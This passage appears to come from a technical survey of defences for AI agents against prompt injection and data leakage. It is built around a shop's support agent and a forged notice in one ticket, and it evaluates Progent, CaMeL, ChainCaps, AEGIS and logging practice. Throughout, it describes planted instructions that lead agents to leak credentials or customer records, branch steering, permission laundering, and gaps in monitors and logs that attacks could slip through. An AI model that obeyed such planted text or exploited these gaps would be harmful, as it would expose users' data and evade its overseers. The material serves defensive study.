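*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that combines certificate checks with access rules. When a user's message arrives, the platform starts a container for that conversation and gives the agent in it a new certificate. The agent can reach internal services only over an encrypted network that checks this certificate before any application code runs, and attribute-based rules limit which services it can connect to. The gateway reads the agent's identity from the connection and passes it to the services further down, so each one can identify the agent making the request. Above the network, relationship-based rules determine who may configure an agent, talk to it or read a conversation. By default, the platform stops the container and deletes the agent's network identity after five idle minutes.

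Agyn also runs each MCP server in its own container next to the agent's and gives passwords and keys only to the container that needs them. An agent that followed an injected instruction to print all credentials would find none in its own container.

The access rules that Benkovich and Valkov describe cover services, agents and conversations but not the arguments of a tool call, so the shop would still need a check like rule 4 in front of its refund tool. They list hard spending caps and wider coverage by relationship rules as unfinished work. Their evaluation is a table comparing five platforms on seven features, and only Agyn has all seven. They report no test attacks on Agyn, so only its design supports the claim that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials.

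### Progent, a policy language for tool calls

The shop can write one policy for all its tickets because they are alike. But a general office assistant may summarise email in one session and book a flight in the next. A policy loose enough for both tasks would let through most attacks, and nobody can write a new policy by hand for each request. Shi and colleagues designed Progent for this situation. A language model writes the policy for each task, and ordinary code enforces it.

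A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool under conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule can allow `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is `alice`. Progent's code checks forbidding rules before allowing ones and blocks any call that matches no rule. A blocked call can end the session or go to the user, but by default the agent receives an error with the reason and a suggestion to try other tools or arguments. A hijacked agent can also retry, but its next call is checked in the same way.

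The policy also has to change as the agent learns more. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes allowing three more tools. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that recipient. The agent then reads a message containing a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the instruction fools the model, the model will also propose allowing `send_email`.

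To tell these changes apart, Progent compares the calls the old and new policies would allow. Write A(P) for the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, if P also allows every call that P′ allows. Any other change is an expansion. There are far too many possible calls to list, so Progent hands the question to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If no such call exists, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. Between approvals the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink, even when an attacker has taken in the model that writes the policy.

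The following table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in tests on AgentDojo and on ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent.

| Benchmark | Set-up | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No defence | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo | First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | Updates on, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |
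| ASB | No defence | 70.3% |
| ASB | Updates on, every expansion approved automatically | 3.9% |
| ASB | Policy written by hand | 0% |

Agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks. When Shi and colleagues tried other models as the agent on AgentDojo, task success stayed level or fell slightly without an attack, and rose under attack. A simpler defence, in which a model picks the permitted tools in advance but their arguments aren't checked, let more attacks through than Progent did, and agents completed fewer tasks with it.

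The main tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, both as the agent and to write the policies. Newer models resist more attacks unaided. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded with no defence and 0.5% with Progent.

In the runs behind the headline figure of 1.0%, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The protection therefore came from how well the model wrote and updated the policies, and the figure does not test the solver's guarantee. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a related objection, that Progent depends on a language model to filter out malicious instructions when it updates a policy. Progent splits this work into two prompts, and the first, which has the model decide whether an update is needed, leaves out the tool result. The solver answers the objection only when somebody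 reviews the expansions, not when the system approves them automatically. The same 2026 paper calls hand-written policies error-prone, a criticism that also applies to the shop's seven rules.

Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, such as a product page whose text leads a shopping agent to prefer one valid option over another. It also does not cover harm done through the agent's text alone, and a chain of individually permitted calls can still do damage. When installed as a proxy, Progent misses tools built into the agent that do not go through MCP. Covering those tools requires adding a few lines to the agent's own code.

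Progent assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that everything the agent reads later may be hostile. Ticket 7731 would also fit this assumption poorly, because the shop's trusted request is only "handle ticket 7731", and the customer's real message and the forged notice both arrive afterwards in the same tool result. If the policy limits email to the address on file, allowing a new address expands the policy, whether the customer or the forger supplied it. The solver will detect the expansion in both cases, but somebody has to work out separately whose address it is.

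### A language model as the decision-maker

In Progent, the model proposes rules and code makes the decision. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) gives language models more of the decision. Its policy decision point consists of one coordinating agent and eight specialists. Three core specialists assess identity, certificates and known threats, and any one of them can deny a request outright. If all the core specialists consulted allow the request, the coordinator consults supporting specialists in areas such as device condition, data-access policy and activity logs.

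Each specialist retrieves up to five relevant policies from a database and returns a recommendation, a trust score s between 0 and 1, and its confidence c in that score. Ordinary code then computes a weighted average over all the specialists consulted,

T = Σ cᵢsᵢ / Σ cᵢ,

and allows the request if T reaches the threshold for that part of the network. In one example four specialists all give a trust score of 1, with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95, so T is 1 and clears the threshold of 0.85. Suppose instead that one of the two less confident specialists had given a score of 0.2. T would fall to 0.83 and the system would deny the request. Had that specialist also reported a confidence of only 0.30, T would be 0.92 and the request would pass. The formula is fixed, but the outcome depends on numbers that a language model has assigned to itself.

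The system automates work that administrators and analysts would otherwise do. It evaluates the evidence, explains each decision in writing, issues or withdraws credentials, notifies an operator and reassesses open sessions every ten minutes. Roy and colleagues tested it in a simulated military network with 160 synthetic requests, 80 that it should have allowed and 80 that it should have denied. It wrongly allowed 3 and wrongly denied 5, an accuracy of 95.0%. A program that applied the same policies as fixed rules decided all 160 correctly.

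The fixed rules took 0.7 milliseconds on a representative request. The agents took about 46 seconds when a core specialist denied a request early and 134 seconds when both groups ran. At 134 seconds per call, the support agent would wait more than six minutes for permission to make its three tool calls. Roy and colleagues ran a single copy of Llama 3.1 without a graphics processor and expect better hardware to help a great deal, but have not tested it. They say the prototype does not support real-time enforcement.

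The fixed rules' perfect score is not very impressive, because the bad requests had faults that are easy to write rules about, such as failed multi-factor authentication and outdated patches. Roy and colleagues argue for agents on other grounds, mainly that they could recognise new threats and spare administrators from writing rules. However, their accuracy test includes no threat that the rules had failed to anticipate. And in one of their two worked cases, the agents consult a database of seven structured rules that somebody still had to write, each with conditions and an effect of "allow" or "deny".

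Hostile text can also mislead a language model that makes access decisions. If the shop's decision point were a language model that read the ticket, the forged notice could include a line meant to influence it, perhaps claiming that staff had already verified the new address. Roy and colleagues did not test prompt injection, and they acknowledge that each of their agents takes request data and retrieved policy text directly into its prompt. They argue that one compromised agent could block access but never grant it alone. But the agents are not independent. They all run on the same model and receive much of the same request, so a passage that misleads one may well mislead the others.

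On this evidence, fixed rules should decide questions with exact answers, such as whether the recipient or the amount is allowed. A model can help with questions that lack exact answers, such as whether an email reveals another customer's details, provided that it can only deny a call or refer it to a person. With that restriction, an attacker who manipulates the model gains nothing beyond what the rules already allow.

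### Asking a person

People can answer some questions that rules and models handle poorly. In the Progent tests, human review reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero. Staff who approve requests all day on top of other work are likely to read them less carefully than reviewers working through a benchmark.

NIST compares the danger of constant permission requests to a known attack on logins. Many companies confirm a login by sending a prompt to the employee's phone. An attacker with a stolen password tries to log in repeatedly, which triggers prompts until the employee taps "approve" to stop them. Users of an agent that constantly asks for permission likewise get used to clicking "allow" so that the work can continue. Because legitimate requests create this habit, an attacker needs only one malicious request to arrive among them. If the user allows it, the record will show that a person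 approved it, which undermines the accountability that approval was meant to provide.

Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval and conclude that the burden is low, but the burden also depends on the number of updates. If the shop handled 1,000 tickets a day with three updates each, 6% would be 180 approvals a day. The shop's percentage could be higher, because much of what its agent legitimately needs to do becomes clear only from the ticket.

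The Five Eyes agencies therefore say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They suggest ranking actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring approval only for those where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. A request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it. NIST mentions another way to reduce the number of approval prompts, which is to have the user approve a plan for the whole task in advance.

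The approver also needs to see the right facts. For a $120 refund under rule 5, the gateway should display the refund amount, the price the customer paid and where the money will go. It should take these from the call and the shop's own records, not from the agent's summary.

The shop may not need staff to decide about the changed email address, because the agent can ask the customer to log in and update it. Once she does, Rule 3 will allow the reply, and whoever wrote the notice would need her password to redirect it.

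## When permitted actions add up to harm

Suppose the shop also has its support agent follow up on late parcels. The agent may now read the full record of the customer who wrote the ticket, including her phone number and notes on past payments. It may also email any outside address, because the shop uses dozens of small couriers whose depots often change their email addresses. The forged notice in ticket 7731 contains a hidden request to send the customer's full record, "to release the parcel", to an address that the forger controls.

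An AI agent handling a customer's ticket can disclose that customer's details to a stranger through two permitted calls. The gateway allows the agent to read the customer's record because the customer wrote the ticket. It also allows the agent to email the details to the stranger because the agent may write to outside addresses.

The gateway could search outgoing emails for the exact phone number, but this would miss any details the agent had summarised or translated. A line such as "she is at home after six" could come from the customer's message, which she wants the courier to see, or from private notes in her record. A check limited to the email receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) uses this argument to prove that a check limited to one agent's information cannot reliably detect violations that span several agents.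 The same argument applies to a check limited to one call.

An agent can leak data without an attacker. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list, which they call permission laundering. On 56 tasks, such failures occurred in 25% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke these failures, so the rates do not describe ordinary office traffic.

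### Splitting the rights between agents

The simplest remedy is to give no agent both rights. One agent reads customer records and another writes to couriers. A hidden instruction that reaches the second agent can't make it open a record.

However, the second agent needs some information about the parcel, and if the first agent passes it free text, that text can include the record. The shop therefore has to restrict what passes between them, such as by using a form that holds only a tracking number, which code checks against the order, and one of five status codes. This form has no room for a phone number, or for anything unusual that the courier needs to know.

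### Rules over the session's history

The shop can keep a single agent if the gateway remembers earlier calls. It could add this rule to its policy:

```
deny  send_email  if recipient is outside the shop
                  and recipient is not the ticket's author
                  and this session has read a customer record
```

*ToolGuardian* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent may query a database and update a project on GitHub, but may not update the project after querying the database. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) generalises the idea by giving each session a sensitivity level that can rise but never fall. When the agent queries a confidential database, the session becomes confidential. If the agent then tries to upload to a public cloud service, the system blocks the upload and revokes the session. The default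 mode is stricter and lets an agent combine only tools with the same classification.

History rules are easy to write, but they block calls based on their order, whether or not any data has moved. Once the support agent has read the record, it cannot even ask a courier for the depot's opening hours, which it could have done a minute earlier.

The rules also stop tracking data when a session ends. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) describes an agent that saves more records than its task requires. In a later session, malicious instructions in an add-on lead it to include all the saved records in a package for a contractor. In the shop, the agent might copy the customer's details into a note on Monday and email the note on Tuesday. Tuesday's history would include reading the note but not reading a customer record.

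### Labels that travel with the data

A third remedy, called information-flow control, attaches the restriction to the data itself. Computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a Microsoft system called Fides, which uses two kinds of label. A confidentiality label records who may receive a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether an untrusted source could have influenced it.

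ChainCaps uses a form of confidentiality label that lists the destinations a value may still reach. When tool t combines inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the output gets the label

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ),

where B(x) is the set of destinations allowed for x, and Pass(t) is the widest set that the operator allows for anything the tool produces. Before an email leaves, ChainCaps checks that its destination is in the set for every value that contributed to it.

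In the shop, there might be three possible destinations: the customer's address on file, the shop's staff, and outside addresses. The customer's label would then pass through the session like this:

| Step | Value or action | Label or requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depot's opening hours, from the courier's website | Customer, staff, outside | |
| 2 | Customer's record | Customer, staff | |
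| 3 | Summary of both | Customer, staff | |
| 4 | Email the summary to the forger | Requires "outside" | Blocked |
| 5 | Email the summary to the customer | Requires "customer" | Allowed |

At step 3, the summary loses "outside" as an allowed destination because the record lacks it. An intersection can't add destinations, so further summarising or translating won't restore it. Jiang and colleagues prove that, without an explicit exception, a value can reach only destinations that all its original sources allowed.

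ChainCaps is a proxy between the agent and its MCP tools. With it, attack success fell to between 0% and 4.8% across five models, and the agents completed 96% to 100% of 26 harmless tasks. These results depend on accurate descriptions of what each tool reads, sends and passes on. In a separate test, the proxy blocked every attack when it used expert descriptions. With naive descriptions, it blocked only 27.3% of attacks, and the agents finished only half of the harmless tasks. Most of the remaining leaks in the main test involved scripts or command shells, which can move data without the proxy detecting it.

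Labels also tend to spread. Once a model has read the customer's record, the proxy can't determine which parts of the model's later output depend on that record. ChainCaps therefore applies the record's restrictions to everything the model writes afterwards, including a question about opening hours. This makes the label as indiscriminate as the history rule. On a set of difficult harmless tasks, Jiang and colleagues found a false positive rate of 45%, which fell to 20% when they cleared the model's accumulated restrictions between tasks.

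The operator can authorise an exception, which ChainCaps records as a single-use signed token for one specific request. Frequent exceptions would again lead staff to approve requests without reading them. Fides reduces the need for exceptions by storing sensitive tool results in variables and showing the planning model only the variables' names. The model can pass a stored result to another tool without reading it, so its other output remains unrestricted.

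### CaMeL fixes the plan before the agent reads anything

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) takes this separation furthest. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, it uses two language models. The privileged model sees the user's trusted request and writes a short program to carry it out. The quarantined model extracts or summarises information from untrusted content, but it has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks those labels against the operator's policies.

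Suppose the shop's trusted request is to look up the order named in ticket 7731 and tell the customer when it will arrive. The privileged model might write:

```
ticket = read_ticket(7731)
number = quarantined_model("Find the order number", ticket)
order  = look_up_order(number)
reply  = quarantined_model("Answer the question", ticket, order)
send_email(address_on_file(7731), reply)
```

The forger's text reaches the quarantined model on the second and fourth lines of the program. It could make the model return the wrong order number or an odd reply, but it can't add a sixth line. An instruction to look up sixty orders fails because the program contains only one lookup. If the forger substitutes another customer's order number, the label on that order won't include the author of ticket 7731 as a permitted reader, so a suitable policy will block the email.

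AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Progent, has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a full run of CaMeL's released code, connected to the benchmark through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack. SecureClaw, the paper's own rival defence, completed 59. The adapter may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage, so the result is better evidence that CaMeL substantially reduces task completion than of the exact size of the reduction.

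In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with newer models. The team, which included Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. With CaMeL, average attack success across five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers caution that this may reflect weak attacks in the benchmark. On a second benchmark, for industrial maintenance, CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

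These runs used no policies on the labels, so they measured only the protection from fixing the plan. The planner in Fides instead chooses one action at a time and relies on policies to block dangerous ones. Costa and colleagues found that Fides stopped every AgentDojo attack when it had suitable policies, but that attacks succeeded without them. With the policies on, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1.

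A plan written in advance can also be checked before it runs. CaMeLoT converts a CaMeL program into a map of every path it could take, and a program called a model checker searches that map for a path that breaks a rule. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan omits the approval, the checker returns the offending path and the privileged model tries to repair the plan before any tool runs. CaMeLoT can also enforce duties, such as eventually closing or escalating every incident ticket, that rules covering only the session's past actions cannot express. The map simplifies loops, so the checker may reject some safe plans.

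### Tasks whose next step depends on the data

CaMeL works best when the privileged model can predict which steps a task will need. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the data turned out to be. If S(d) is the set of sequences that solve the task when the data is d, the condition is

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d.

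A request to complete today's items in a to-do app fails this test, because the work depends on the items. "Handle ticket 7731" also fails, since a ticket might concern a late parcel, a refund or a broken kettle. Peters-Gill and colleagues attributed most of the CaMeL agents' task failures to the model fixing its plan before it saw the data.

The privileged model can write a branch for each kind of ticket and have the quarantined model choose among them. This becomes difficult when there are many possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The agents' plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, because they had to allow for pop-ups and failed clicks. The best versions kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models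 without this protection.

An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. To demonstrate it, they placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked the notice as part of its normal routine. In the shop, hidden text could make a delivery question look like a refund request. The text could not create a new branch, but the program could take a refund branch that the privileged model had already written, so the shop would still need its limit on refund amounts.

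### Harm inside an allowed flow

Labels describe where data came from and where it may go, but not whether it is true. Suppose the hidden text makes the quarantined model add a link to a fake payment page to its reply. The email goes to the right customer and contains only information she may see, so the confidentiality labels permit it. The integrity label would mark the reply as untrusted, but it would mark every reply based on a customer's message the same way, so a rule against sending untrusted text would stop the agent from answering anyone. The shop could instead ban links, or limit the agent to filling in a delivery date in a fixed template, but either would make the replies less helpful.

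The cross-session paper gives an example in which nothing confidential leaks. An agent saves a misleading status for a customer problem, and in a later session it uses that status to write a public help page saying the problem has been solved.

Labels also record the channel data arrived through, which may not show who wrote it. The customer's own words and the notice she pasted get the same label, so the labels can't be used to determine whose reply address is in ticket 7731.

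The software that tracks labels can also miss a dependency. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a gap that Garby, Gordon and Sands found in CaMeL's interpreter. For example, a program might set `urgent` to "no" and change it to "yes" only if the ticket contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the second assignment never runs, and `urgent` can keep its trusted label even though the ticket determined its value.

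### Groups of agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues also showed that giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL does not protect the group. In their test, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' data from a database, and another sent messages. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

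The first two agents handled the database text as untrusted data, and their programs did not change. But the coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted, including the planted instruction, and wrote a program that sent both the Slack message and the email. The applicants' data leaked even though every agent had followed the plan CaMeL gave it.

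The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model can read, and data, which is held in variables that the model cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Multi-CaMeL reduced attack success from 0.2% to zero on the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, but lowered task completion on the maintenance benchmark by a further 3.2 points on average. The guarantee covers agents arranged in a tree, where each has one parent, but not agents that message one another freely or share a memory.

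Permissions can also get lost without an attack. *MasDrift* (2026) tests whether the user's limits survive when cooperating agents divide an ordinary task among themselves. A user might ask for a refund to be prepared but not issued. If the first agent passes on only "refund for order 48213", the agent with access to the refund tool may issue it. The confidentiality labels would still be correct, because the missing information concerns what the user authorised. The gateway would have to carry that limit, as well as the labels, along the delegation chain.

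One way to catch such failures is to review the agents' combined outputs. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, count a defence as successful only if it blocks the prohibited use of information and still allows the authorised one to be completed. In their controlled experiments, this review cut the success rate of prohibited uses from 86.0% to zero, with no loss of authorised work. It requires access to all the outputs, which may be impossible when the agents belong to different companies. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes privacy harms in which every step is lawful and the damage appears only across the whole chain, so a review of one company's part will miss it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research, concludes that nobody can yet state a privacy policy for an entire agent workflow and guarantee its enforcement from end to end.

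### Binding an agent to its task on a supercomputer

One advantage of a shared supercomputer over a chain of companies is that a single operator controls all the machines. Li and colleagues use this control in AEGIS, their proposed defence against hijacked agents. AEGIS gives each agent a profile of permitted behaviour for its task, covering files, network addresses, tools, running time and memory, and data sharing with other agents. A user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model derive it from the task description.

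AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job number assigned by Slurm, the software that schedules work on the machines. An attacker therefore cannot substitute a looser profile once the job is running. This binding establishes both which program is running and what task it is supposed to perform, whereas a certificate would establish only the former.

A monitor on each machine records the agent's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to an address. Every second, it sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares it with the agent's profile. The verifier also raises an alert if one agent writes to a file and another reads it soon afterwards, unless their profiles allow them to share data. Depending on the severity of a violation, AEGIS can slow the job, remove its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

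Li and colleagues tested four attacks on one 256-core machine, three times each. The attacks used poisoned shared files, text planted by another user's job, a compromised tool, and two agents that cooperated to move data out. AEGIS detected all of them, with a median delay of about half a second. It limits leaks but does not fully prevent them, because the agents had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes by the time it detected them, which is enough for a password or an access key.

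Li and colleagues ran their other comparisons on simulated activity, using their own versions of the competing defences. A filter for outgoing data, a file audit and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four attacks, and behavioural analytics applied to each agent separately caught none. When they switched off any one of AEGIS's four specialised checks, the system missed exactly one attack. One of those checks, a list of known injection patterns, is off by default, so the default configuration would have caught three of the four attacks.

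AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 harmless actions in six workflows, but that is a small sample. Even if the actions had been independent and chosen at random, the result would be consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 7% at 95% confidence. All four attacks broke a rule in the profile or matched a known pattern. An agent that read only permitted files and sent a little of their contents to its approved model provider, within its data allowance, would break no rule.

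## What the logs record and how a baseline is built from them

Comparing an agent's activity with a baseline might show that it is unusual even if the agent breaks none of AEGIS's rules. But software can learn what is usual only from the records the operator keeps, and the most widely shared format for those records omits some of the most useful facts by default.

### The fields of a useful record

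OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programs a common way to report what they do. Its basic record, called a span, covers one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. Each span has a start and end time, an identifier for its trace (the whole chain of work it belongs to), and a link to its parent (the span that started it). The project also has conventions for generative AI, and OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the fields they define for facts specific to models and agents.

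In the shop, the record of ticket 7731 would need the facts in the following table. Tokens here are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, not access tokens.

| Fact | OpenTelemetry field | Span that carries it | Value in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end of the span | Every span | 10:02:41, 0.3 seconds |
| Parent call | Parent span | Every span except the first | The agent's run for ticket 7731 |
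| Session | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Agent run, model call | Ticket 7731 |
| Agent | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Agent run | `support-agent`, version 4.2 |
| Model version | `gen_ai.response.model` | Model call | The exact model that replied |
| Tokens | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Model call | 2,841 in, 256 out |
| Tool | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Tool call | `send_email` |
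| Arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Tool call, if switched on | Recipient and text |
| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Tool call, if switched on | The mail server's confirmation |
| User | None in the AI list | | Customer 5512 |
| Decision | None in the AI list | | Allowed under rule 3, policy version 18 |

The last two rows matter most for access control. The conventions began as a way for developers to trace model calls and their cost, and their AI fields don't record the person behind a request or the outcome of a policy check. The shop would have to add both, taking the customer's identity from the access token and the policy decision from the gateway.

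The conventions for tool-call spans do not list the agent or the session either. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* puts them on the span for the agent's whole run, so analysis software has to follow the parent links up to that span:

```
invoke_agent support-agent         the whole session
├── chat                           model call 1
├── execute_tool read_ticket       tool call 1
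├── chat                           model call 2
├── execute_tool look_up_order     tool call 2
├── chat                           model call 3
├── execute_tool send_email        tool call 3
└── chat                           model call 4
```

If a link breaks, the email has no known sender. Broken links used to be common with MCP because the agent and the MCP server produced separate traces. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains that the conventions now let the agent pass its trace identifier to the server, so the server's span appears under the agent's. Under the same conventions, the MCP software should add its details to an existing tool-call span instead of creating a second one. Without that rule, the shop could count every tool call twice.

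Logs of model calls have separate fields for the model the program requested and the model that replied. A program may request `gpt-4o` and get a reply from `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. A baseline needs the second name because the provider can change which model the first name refers to without the customer changing anything.

The field names are still changing. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved the AI conventions to their own repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project still labelled them "Development" and had made no official release from the new repository by 21 August. Older software keeps using the earlier names unless its operator switches them. Two programs in the same company may therefore record the same fact under different names, and a detector that looks for only one name will miss the traffic recorded under the other.

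### Metadata and content

Metadata consists of facts about a call, such as who made it, when, with which tool and with how many tokens. Content is the text of the call, including prompts, tool arguments, tool results and replies. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against capturing content by default, because it is expensive to store, may be subject to regulation, and may need tighter access rules than operational data. Developers who want to capture it can attach it directly to the spans, which mostly suits test systems. For production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, the conventions recommend storing content separately and putting only a reference on the span.

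Logging of tool arguments is also off by default. The shop's record would therefore show that the support agent sent an email at 10:02, but not who received it. Ticket 7731 would look the same in the record whether or not the reply had been redirected.

The shop can log a few facts about the content without logging the content itself. Its gateway already compares the recipient with the address on file, so it can record whether they match without recording the address. It can also record a keyed hash, a code computed from the address and a secret key, which shows whether two emails went to the same address. But an investigator can use these facts only for questions that somebody anticipated, and will need the email's text to find out what it disclosed.

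Storing everything creates a serious privacy risk because the agent's program sends the whole history again with each model call. In ticket 7731, the customer's message appears in the result of the first tool call and in the input of the next three model calls, so the log would contain four copies of it, along with three copies of her name and address from the order record. The log becomes a second customer database, and anyone who can open the traces to fix a fault can read it. If the customer asks the shop to delete her data, the shop has to find every copy. Whether storing content justifies this risk depends on how many more attacks a detector catches with it, which researchers have measured on agents' tool-call records.

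### Altered and missing records

An intruder who can write to the log can remove the evidence. One way to expose this is a hash chain. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) includes one in a wider design for monitoring agents. AEBA is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI submitted it as an individual in April 2026, with an expiry date of 17 October. It is not a standard, but it covers the whole path from log entry to alert in unusual detail.

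In AEBA, the agent or the system that runs it signs each event and gives it the next number in the agent's sequence. The event also contains a fingerprint of the one before it. If eₙ is event n, its fingerprint field is

pₙ = SHA-256(eₙ₋₁),

where SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into a short code, and in practice gives different data a different code. Suppose an intruder deletes event 41. Event 42 still contains the fingerprint of event 41, which doesn't match event 40. If he alters event 41 instead, its fingerprint changes and the link breaks. To hide either change, he would have to rebuild and re-sign every later event, and he can't do that without the signing key.

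The chain can't detect two kinds of missing events. If someone deletes the newest events, the shorter chain still has every link intact, so a separate machine should receive each event as soon as it happens. The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If a compromised host doesn't record the email to the forger, the next event gets the number the email would have had. AEBA lists suppression by the host among the threats its chain addresses, but the chain protects only events that already have a number. In the shop, the mail server's log would still show the email.

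A hash chain also makes it harder to delete personal data, since removing a customer's message from an event would break the next link. The shop can avoid this by storing the message elsewhere and putting only a keyed hash of it in the chain. In AEBA's sample payment record, the recipient appears as a hash.

Much larger gaps come from traffic that never reaches the gateway. Wang, writing for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, says a gateway misses work inside the agent's program, tools on the same machine, and direct calls to the model provider. A member of the shop's staff who runs an agent on a laptop with a personal API key would leave no record in the gateway's log. Recording local steps requires adding logging to the agent's harness. For direct calls on the shop's own account, the shop can compare the provider's bill with its log. If the provider billed 9 million tokens and the gateway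 recorded 8 million, some calls are bypassing the gateway.

Many operators also discard records deliberately, keeping only a sample of their traces to save money. A 10% sample is enough to estimate average response times, but it will usually omit the one session in which the agent emailed the forger.

### From records to a baseline

Security teams rarely have many labelled examples of attacks to learn from. Ma, Yang and Chen (2026), in *LLM4Log*, review 145 papers on analysing software logs with language models, and list scarce labels and changing log formats among the main difficulties even for ordinary software. A baseline needs no labels, because the software learns from activity that is mostly normal. The usual steps are:

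1. **Choose the entity.** The shop decides whose behaviour to describe. This could be the support agent, each customer it serves, or each session.
2. **Extract features.** Software turns the raw records into numbers, such as lookups per ticket, emails per hour, or the share of calls that go to each tool.
3. **Fit.** It summarises each feature over a past period, for instance by its mean and how widely it varies.
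4. **Score.** It measures how far new activity departs from that summary.
5. **Update.** It adds recent activity to the summary and drops the oldest, so that the baseline follows the business.

In the second step, the shop needs to keep missing values separate from zeros. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software should leave out a token count it cannot easily obtain. If the shop treated that gap as a zero, a logging fault would look like an agent that had stopped using tokens.

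AEBA's minimum set of features includes the rate of events per minute, the mix of event types, the number of different tools, the cost per task, the hours of activity, and how concentrated an agent's payments are on a few recipients. AEBA requires two baselines for each agent and recommends a rolling window of 24 hours for one and 90 days for the other. The 24-hour baseline reacts quickly, and the 90-day baseline serves as a reference when the shorter one drifts.

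Commercial products use similar features. The security company Exabeam has extended its behavioural analytics software to agents under the name Agent Behavior Analytics. In the announcement *What's New in New-Scale April 2026*, the company's product marketing director says the software models request volumes, token use, tool calls and outbound communication, for both users and the agents acting for them (Chelmo, 2026). In one example, the software raises an alert when an agent that normally writes summaries starts making many calls to outside services. Exabeam claims to cover all ten categories in a well-known list of risks from agents. The announcement is evidence of what the product measures, but it gives no detection or false positive rates from which to judge how well the product detects attacks.

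### A score for volume

Suppose the shop gives the support agent one more tool, which exports a customer's order history as a file for customers who ask for their data. Over the past few months, the agent has made an average of 12 exports a day, with a standard deviation of 3. (The standard deviation measures how far a typical day lies from the average.) One day, it makes 30. The simplest volume score counts the standard deviations between the new value and the mean:

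z = (x − μ) / σ = (30 − 12) / 3 = 6.

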